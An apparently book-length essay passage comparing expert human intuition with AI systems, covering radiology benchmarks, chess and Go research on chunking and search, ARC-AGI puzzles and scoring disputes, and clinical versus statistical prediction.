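Multimodal models can answer questions about many kinds of scan, unlike the system in MASAI, which only reads mammograms. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on 50 difficult cases, each a single X-ray, CT or MRI image with one clear diagnosis. An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%.

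The cases somewhat favoured people, because the two radiologists who chose them included only conditions that both had come across in the previous five years. Datta and colleagues used reverse image search to check that the pictures were not in public collections, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's new model scored 51% through its web page and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning. This was real progress, but the claim that Gemini surpassed trainees is doubtful. In the original paper, the trainees' separate scores for CT, MRI and X-rays average about 56% when weighted by the number of cases, not 45%. If the separate scores are right, Gemini roughly matched the trainees.

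A second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also tests whether models are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results for 16 models. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know" for zero points. Confident answers gained full points if correct and lost the same number if wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, however, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

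The scoring explains how both results can be true. With 200 cases and a maximum of 2,000, a fully confident answer earns 10 points if it is correct and loses 10 if it is wrong. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it had answered "I don't know" to half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses. Several models could have raised their scores this way, because they guessed on cases they should have left to a radiologist.

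This is worth testing because a doctor can check a case that a model declines but may act on a confident mistake. The scoring rule is crude, though, because if rewards and penalties shrink equally as stated confidence falls, someone who is 60% sure gets the best average score by claiming to be certain. The leading models on this measure also predate GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers have yet to publish the full paper.

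Other tests suggest that general models have more trouble with seeing than with medical knowledge. In *ABRA* (2026), ten models operated the software that radiologists use to view scans. The models scored between 0.69 and 1.00 on marking abnormalities in the scan when the researchers gave them the findings, but none scored above 0.25 when they had to find the abnormalities themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 1.00 to 0.02, so difficulty using the software can't explain its low score.

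Astra shows a similar contrast in the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues. It scored 86.0 on questions about medical images, where people scored 45.5. On microscopy and pathology it scored only 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a specialist model and 82.0 for people. The pathology score measures how well a model labels cells and tissue, giving rare types the same weight as common ones. It is not the percentage of diagnoses a model got right. The general models could often find a cell's nucleus but couldn't tell what type of cell it was.

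Training on medical images does not guarantee better results. In RadLE 2.0, models with medical training did worse than the leading general models and were often confidently wrong. Harrison.ai reports the opposite for its own radiology model, which was trained on six million imaging studies. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model That Can Draft Reports* (2026) reports a median score of 86.5 on an exam for British radiologists, above the average pass mark of 73.2. No other model the company tested passed.

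Both results may be correct, since the models and tests differed, but independent researchers would need to repeat the exam. The company's own public benchmark no longer allows a fair comparison. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the closure of an American teaching atlas has left too few usable cases with open-ended questions, only 69.

Another company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, claims that its models find what radiologists overlook. Its *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* describes 237,905 scans that radiologists had already read without AI. Panels of radiologists then checked a sample of the findings without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. On chest X-rays, the models added an average of 43% more confirmed findings, apparently relative to the number in the original reports. If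 that is the right baseline, ordinary reports leave out a great deal. But the models may also miss findings that radiologists reported, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the models or the radiologists read scans better.

### New scanners, hospitals and patients

A model that reads scans well at one hospital may do worse at another. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained models on X-rays from some American hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on X-rays from the outside hospitals.

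Part of the reason was that the programs could tell almost perfectly where an X-ray came from, and about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. Ranking every X-ray from the first system above every X-ray from the second would give an AUC of 0.86 on the combined set, without any information about the patients' lungs. A program that learns this shortcut looks skilled until it is tested at a hospital where the shortcut doesn't work. Radiologists who change hospitals may also need time to adjust, but they would not mistake the style of an X-ray for a sign of disease.

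In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray programs wrongly cleared patients from under-served groups, such as Hispanic women, more often than other patients. An average score for the whole population can hide this difference.

Developers respond by training on scans from more places and machines, testing at hospitals that supplied no training data, and adjusting the threshold to local patients. Harrison.ai says it used outside data for its exam. The developers of the MASAI system used more than 200,000 mammograms to train and test it, and the trial then used it in a real screening programme. These measures make failure less likely, but they can't cover every future change of scanner or population. MASAI involved one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, so a hospital with different equipment would still need to check the model on its own patients,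 and again after each upgrade.

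## Expert intuition in chess and Go

Psychologists know more about intuition in chess than in almost any other field. Chess players find out within hours whether a plan worked, whereas a radiologist may never learn that a patient they cleared had a tumour. Chess players can also see everything relevant on the board, so chess meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition about as well as any human activity. Machines long ago surpassed the best people at chess and at Go, a game in which players place stones to surround territory. But the machines won partly by calculating far more moves than people can, so their victories alone don't show that a machine can learn intuition.

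Chess and Go players also have ratings, which measure skill far more precisely than a job title does. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A player with a 400-point lead should average about 0.91. An ordinary club player might be rated 1,500, and the title of grandmaster requires 2,500.

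### What masters see in five seconds

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think. Masters considered better moves, but they did not consider more moves or look much further ahead. According to de Groot, the former world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares.

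Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated an earlier memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. After one look at a position from the middle of a real game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the same pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage disappeared, so his general memory was evidently no better than the other players'.

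In a further test, he recognised four of nine positions but placed only slightly more pieces correctly in those four (83%) than in the other five (79%), so he was not simply recalling famous games either.

Chess masters recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do. An extra 400 rating points help a player to place about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that had used random positions, and the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would win 12 or more with probability (13 + 1)/2¹³, or 0.0017. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, whose three players were too few to support the claim, repeated in textbooks for decades, that masters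 have no advantage at all on random positions.

### Chunks, working memory and years of practice

Chase and Simon explained these results by chunking, which means storing several items in memory as one familiar unit. A master remembers a castled king and the three pawns in front of it as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember four separate pieces. They located the boundaries between chunks by timing players as they put the pieces down. Players placed some pieces in quick succession and then paused for two seconds or more, apparently while they retrieved the next chunk. The theory also accounts for the small advantage on random boards, because a master knows so many patterns that a few turn up by chance.

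Chunks matter because working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has little room. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts that George Miller estimated its capacity at about seven chunks and that Nelson Cowan later revised this to about four. *Representational recoding and capacity limits* expresses the effect of chunking as *C* ∝ *K* · *I*, where *K* is the number of units a person can hold and *I* is the average information in each. Practice barely changes *K* but can greatly increase *I*. To hold 24 pieces in four units, a master needs chunks of six pieces on average. In later experiments, masters usually rebuilt positions from no more than three chunks, the largest with as many as 15 pieces. Chase and Simon had therefore probably underestimated how large chunks can be.

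The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. It comes from comparing people's recall with that of computer simulations that have learned different numbers of patterns, and some critics think it is too high. The number depends partly on whether the same arrangement of pieces in different parts of the board counts as one pattern or several. Masters remember mirror images of real positions less well than the real positions, which suggests that they store the arrangement separately for each part of the board.

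Simon and Chase thought it took about 10,000 hours, or ten years, of intense practice and study to reach a high level. A player who learned 50,000 chunks in that time would learn one every twelve minutes. The 10,000-hour figure is only a rough average. In a 2007 survey of Argentine players, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that one player became a master after about 3,000 hours, while another needed more than 23,000.

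Expert players still need to calculate, but recognising patterns helps them choose which moves to consider and judge the position at the end of a line of moves. Gobet and Simon argue in *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) that it also explains how masters can play well in very fast games, or against many opponents at once, when they have little time to look ahead.

### Ten bits a second

Even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) treats this as one example of a general limit. It estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in about a billion. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits.

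The main example is a fast typist copying a text at 120 words a minute, which is two words or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist's rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

Tasks that depend less on finger movements give similar results. A record-holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before starting. Since the cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, that is 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

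Chess memory fits the estimate surprisingly well. If a master knows 50,000 equally common chunks, identifying one takes about 15.6 bits, so remembering four after five seconds means taking in about 12 bits a second. A beginner remembers four separate pieces, and each could be any of 12 kinds on any of 64 squares. Those 768 possibilities amount to 9.6 bits per piece, or nearly 8 bits a second. The calculation is rough, since some chunks are much more common than others, but it suggests that the master takes in information only somewhat faster than the beginner and remembers four times as many pieces mainly because of what he already knows.

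Critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but says that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, ten times a second takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second.

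This figure counts every possible position of the joints as a separate message, whereas Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the outcome of a task. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) suggests that the two can differ so much because a simple decision, such as turning one face of a cube, sets off an elaborate movement that the spinal cord, the muscles and the cube itself help to control. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they don't rule out faster thought inside the brain. Zheng and Meister's estimate is therefore good evidence about how fast people make deliberate choices, but much weaker evidence about how much the brain computes.

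A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys less than five bits, however much skill the choice takes. A low information rate therefore does not imply poor judgement. Computing speed helps most when a program can use it to examine many possibilities, as in chess, but it does not supply the knowledge of which cues matter. This is a reason to doubt Zheng and Meister's expectation that machines will excel at everything people do simply because computing power keeps doubling.

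### A chess program that does not look ahead

The nearest machine equivalent of a master's first impression is a program that judges moves without working out what might follow. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built one at Google DeepMind. To build it, they took about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time, spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

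Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. During a game, it predicts the chance of winning for every legal move and plays the move with the highest, without examining the opponent's replies.

The network could not have played well from memory, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.3% of which had starting positions in the training data. The chess program AlphaZero solved 95.6%, using search to explore possible moves and replies before choosing.

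The network was rated 2,895 against people on Lichess in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but Lichess ratings are not on the same scale as the international ratings used for titles, and the network played no slow games against people. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299. People often resign lost positions while programs play on, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

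The network also had some help from Stockfish. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network sometimes switched from one winning plan to another and could end up with a draw. So when both programs gave each of the network's five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning, Stockfish chose among them. This can't explain how the network reached such positions, but it probably raised the network's rating.

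Even so, the result is strong evidence that a machine can learn something that works like chess intuition. People playing blitz have time for some calculation, so they were using intuition and a little search against a network that did hardly any search. But the network learned a compressed version of Stockfish's evaluations, which Stockfish had produced by searching. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than the engine it learns from.

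### What search adds

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero showed that a network can also learn without copying human games. It began by playing random moves against itself. For each position, its network picks out promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then uses those moves to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training the network to predict the moves that the search found makes the next search better. Chase and Simon describe human skill in a similar way, as slow reasoning that practice turns into fast perception.

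In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues rated the same network with and without search. Ruoss and colleagues rated two chess programs, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, both with and without search in a tournament among programs.

| Program | Network alone | Network with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
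| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |

The Go and chess ratings are on different scales, and the chess programs used only a small amount of search. Even with that little search, each chess program would score about 93% or 94% against its own network playing alone. In Go, the rating formula implies that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the program with search, though nobody can test a gap that large directly.

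Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055. That was just below the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, but well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. So the network's intuition was probably around professional level, and search accounted for the rest of AlphaGo Zero's superiority. This supports the view that machines benefit from being free of human limits, because no person can examine thousands of continuations a second.

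Later networks rely less on search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a transformer designed for chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, it outperforms their own networks of similar size while using less computation. The transformer can recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that a stronger opponent can't break down. Recognising one usually takes long calculation. Also in 2024, John Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind reported grandmaster-level chess from a language model that examined about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster does.

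Superhuman strength has not made these systems dependable in unfamiliar positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program that combines a network with search. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it loses to ordinary amateurs. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo responds too late. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Later attempts to remove the weakness through further training stopped the known attacks but not newly trained ones.

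Dreyfus expected learning systems to make exactly this kind of error. Yet KataGo beats top professionals in normal play. Its intuition is better than theirs in common positions but much worse in a few strange ones, so a rating measures strength only in the kinds of games used to calculate it.

### How many games it takes to learn

People learn chess from far fewer games than networks do. Someone who spent 10,000 hours of practice entirely on ten-minute games would play 60,000 of them. AlphaZero trained on 44 million, over 700 times as many. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on 10 million games, along with Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move.

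The comparison is not quite fair to the machines, because a child who takes up chess already has years of experience with shapes, goals and opponents. Players also study other people's games, and a coach can explain in a sentence what a network has to infer from thousands of results. But even at 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, a person would take in less than 4 gigabytes in total. People must therefore learn much more from each example than these networks do.

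Neural networks' need for data hardly matters in chess or Go, where a computer can easily generate games and the rules determine who won, but it matters a great deal elsewhere. A firefighting program cannot be trained on 44 million real house fires, and a rare disease may have only a few hundred recorded cases. When Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on 10,000 games, the larger ones began to overfit, meaning they learned peculiarities of those games that did not carry over to new positions. A medical model trained on a few hundred scans runs the same risk.

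Sometimes a machine can learn from much less data. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues gave a program two hours of play on each of 26 video games, and its median score was higher than the human one. The program learned how each game worked and used its own predictions to plan ahead. This is promising for fields with little data, but only if a few examples are enough to learn an accurate model of the subject. That is far more likely for a simple video game than for a patient.

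### From amateur to champion

In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered amateur chess tournaments and played at about the level of a modest club player. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go, programs of the 1980s played like beginners. By 2012 the program Zen could beat a top professional, Masaki Takemiya, with a four-stone head start, which put it at roughly the level of a strong amateur. Four years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

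The climb from beginner to champion thus took about thirty years in both games, but in Go the last part went very quickly once researchers had found a better method. Single programs have since made the whole climb in hours. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to go from random moves to surpassing the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, and AlphaZero took four to overtake Stockfish at chess. But AlphaZero used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games, and its designers could draw on decades of research. These training times show how quickly a working method can pass through the range of human skill, but not how long it takes to find one for a new task.

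People can also learn from what the machines discovered. Sotala argued that AI systems would come to represent situations much as human experts do, because experts have already found the cues that matter most. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found partial support for this by showing that AlphaZero's network represents many familiar chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that people did not already have. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns linked to its choice of plan, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples.

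Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better the second time. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual positions. But the grandmasters learned from examples alone, without explanations in words, and players also build up chunks from examples.

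## Working out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed puzzles that each follow a rule the solver has not met before. Stored patterns, like those a chess master builds up over thousands of hours of play, should therefore help as little as possible. In March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1% on the newest version, but by November several had almost perfect scores. The claim that "humans solve 100%" of the puzzles does not mean that a typical person solves them all.

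### Rules from a few coloured grids

Chollet released the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he and his colleagues define as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Each task shows two to six pairs of small grids of coloured cells. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes rules such as letting objects fall as if under gravity or removing everything except the largest shape.

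Suppose the first grid of one pair contains a red square of nine cells, a blue bar of four and two green dots, and the second contains only the red square. The rule could be to keep the red shape, the square or the largest shape. In the next pair, a blue L of seven cells is kept and a small red square is removed. Only keeping the largest shape fits both pairs, and most people would see that at once.

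Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at one task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. AlphaZero, for example, trained on 44 million games of chess. The paper proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, given what it already knows. Its puzzles therefore require only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) adds that every task is unique, which rules out memorised answers.

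This worked for years. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose sharply only in 2024, when programs began to do much more computation on each new task. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average instead of half a minute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second.

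Familiarity probably explains some of this success. When ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, examined Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that code, but the prompt had not mentioned it. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles for training. Cognizant's researchers trained a tiny model on ARC puzzles alone for about four hours on one chip. It scored roughly 76% on a public ARC-AGI-1 set but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

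### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, a newcomer has to find out by trial and error which keys move what and what the guards do. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

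The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and a model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so a player who finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can't score above (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 67%.

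This rule penalises blind trial and error and rewards players who learn a lot from each move. Thinking slowly does not lower the score, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only moves that affect the game.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

Each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two people, but the average test-taker's score is usually given as 60%. That figure may be too high for the hidden tasks on which models compete. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that nine or ten people tried each hidden task and about 4.8 solved it on average, which gives an average score of 53% or lower.

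For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The reported number of participants is 486 in its technical paper, 458 in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, and approximately 500 in a later post. Each person had 90 minutes and tried about nine games, once each. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

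That rule guarantees that "humans" solve 100% of the games, because it removes any game that people failed to solve. It lets through many games that most people can't finish. If each person has probability *p* of finishing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹.

With *p* at 20%, a game still has a 62% chance of being kept.

ARC Prize has published the human results for the 25 public games. People finished a game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who played one of the hardest did. The hidden games that determine a model's official score are considerably harder for both people and machines.

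The published results also imply that an average player would score at most about 64% across the 25 games under the rules for models. This limit assumes that everyone matched the baseline on every level they finished. Many players used more actions than the baseline, so the true figure must be lower.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of finishers is even. If four of eleven players finish a level, the third-best finisher sets the baseline and the seven who didn't finish have no effect on it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's result, but changed this because one lucky run could distort the score.

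*momom2's Shortform* called the contrast between 100% for humans and below 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the testers had chosen their method to get a striking result. This is a fair objection to the headline, but the scoring alone doesn't explain the low machine scores at launch. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%, so it must have failed to finish at least seven-eighths of the levels, weighted so that later levels count for more.

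### Six months of progress and two harnesses

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The harnesses differ in how much of the model's reasoning they keep. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record gets too long, this harness compresses the older part instead of cutting it off.

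| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

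With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned. So its main difficulty in the Standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had already worked out.

OpenAI had argued for this kind of memory in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the poor result to the official harness, which left out features that commercial developers normally use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard harness to compare models fairly. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

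ARC Prize is right about how to rank models from different companies, and 62.7% is the figure to use. OpenAI's launch table exaggerates Astra's lead because it compares Astra's 99.9% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which did not have the same memory features.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people. People in the testing centre could remember why they had made their last move, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. The model's record is far longer and more exact than anything a person could remember, and the participants had no scratch pad, but by the argument from human limits, a better memory is an advantage machines can have. ARC Prize is stricter and holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too.

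A harness can also contain human solutions, which would make its score meaningless as a comparison with people. In tests for the ARC-AGI-3 paper, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also released a harness that solves every public game by replaying people's moves. The Provider Adapter has no such strategies built in, and ARC Prize used it on non-public games.

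### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even when a model could finish a game, it would need much more exploration than a person. Instead, leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

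Astra saved moves partly by keeping notes in a shorthand it developed for each game. It recorded coordinates, the lengths of moving parts, the rules it had inferred and the planned order of its next actions. In a game that involved carrying things, one line recorded the turn number, the player's exact position and direction, and that its hands were empty. People can hold only a few such items in mind at once, so they may need to press a key again to check something they have forgotten.

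The comparison is uneven, though. Astra could reason at length between moves without lowering its score. People had about 20 minutes per game before the testers prompted them to stop, and they earned $5 for each game they finished. This gave them good reason to be quick but little reason to save moves, since pressing a key to see what happens is often faster than working it out. People paid to use as few actions as possible would probably have set a tougher baseline.

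The games also require little perception from the models. OpenAI reports that in its July runs the model received each screen as text, while people see coloured pictures. This helps explain why Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most successful players but still miscount rings in a picture.

### What people and machines cost

ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished. If people finish 42% of games, as they did in the public set, each finished game costs about $35. Averaged over the 55 games in the set used to test Astra, its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game and its 62.7% run about $475. People are probably slower and less successful on these harder games, but even if they finished only one in ten, each finished game would cost about $133.

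ARC Prize also estimates the cost of the energy a participant's brain uses. At 20 watts, a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, worth about 0.6 cents. For anyone deciding whether to hire a person or use a machine, wages are a better comparison with the price of running Astra, because that price presumably covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity.

Machines had already become cheap to use on the older puzzles. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.90 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, while people received $5 per task plus $115 to $150 for turning up.

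### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test has almost no room left to measure improvement. Its launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that Astra is "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize agrees that Astra has passed the human baseline for action efficiency and calls the result a step change, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world is much messier.

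Training on many similar games may also have made these games less unfamiliar than they look. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two versions. To make such training less useful, it designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, so Astra's score is still fairly strong evidence against Dreyfus's view that learning systems can't generalise to new situations as people do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes a further check, which is to change a task in ways that either preserve or alter its underlying structure and see whether the solver changes its behaviour only when the structure changes. A model that relied on superficial resemblance to its training games should fail this check.

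Other companies caught up quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, followed in November by 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. Scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* can come from either harness, so the newer models would not necessarily beat Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness.

Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently quite different from working out what to do in a new game, where the player has to produce the examples.

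ARC Prize had begun work on a fourth version by March 2026 and was planning a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). Since Astra's result, the organisation has been considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations. Setting a human baseline for this may be much harder than counting key presses, since few members of the public could come up with an innovation in a 90-minute session.

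## Diagnosis and prediction about individual people

A hidden rule determines every answer in ARC Prize's puzzles, but whether a released prisoner will reoffend is not fixed in advance, and a doctor often has to name a likely disease before the decisive test results arrive. When psychologists have compared expert judgements about individual people with simple formulas, the formulas have usually done at least as well. In 2026 language models also outscored doctors at diagnosing difficult cases from written records, though the conditions favoured the models.

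### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the information the same way every time, based on how such information was related to outcomes in past cases. Meehl, who treated patients himself, found about twenty studies that had compared the two on outcomes such as college grades and parole violations. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

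William Grove and colleagues brought together 136 studies comparing experts with formulas in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. This lead is modest, but even a tie favours the formula if it costs almost nothing to use. Formulas kept their lead over experienced experts, and experts did worse relative to formulas when they had information from an interview.

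Formulas have a weaker record in diagnosing particular medical conditions. In the few studies that compare doctors with formulas, the formulas are rarely better. Doctors and formulas often differ mainly in how much evidence is needed to classify someone as ill.

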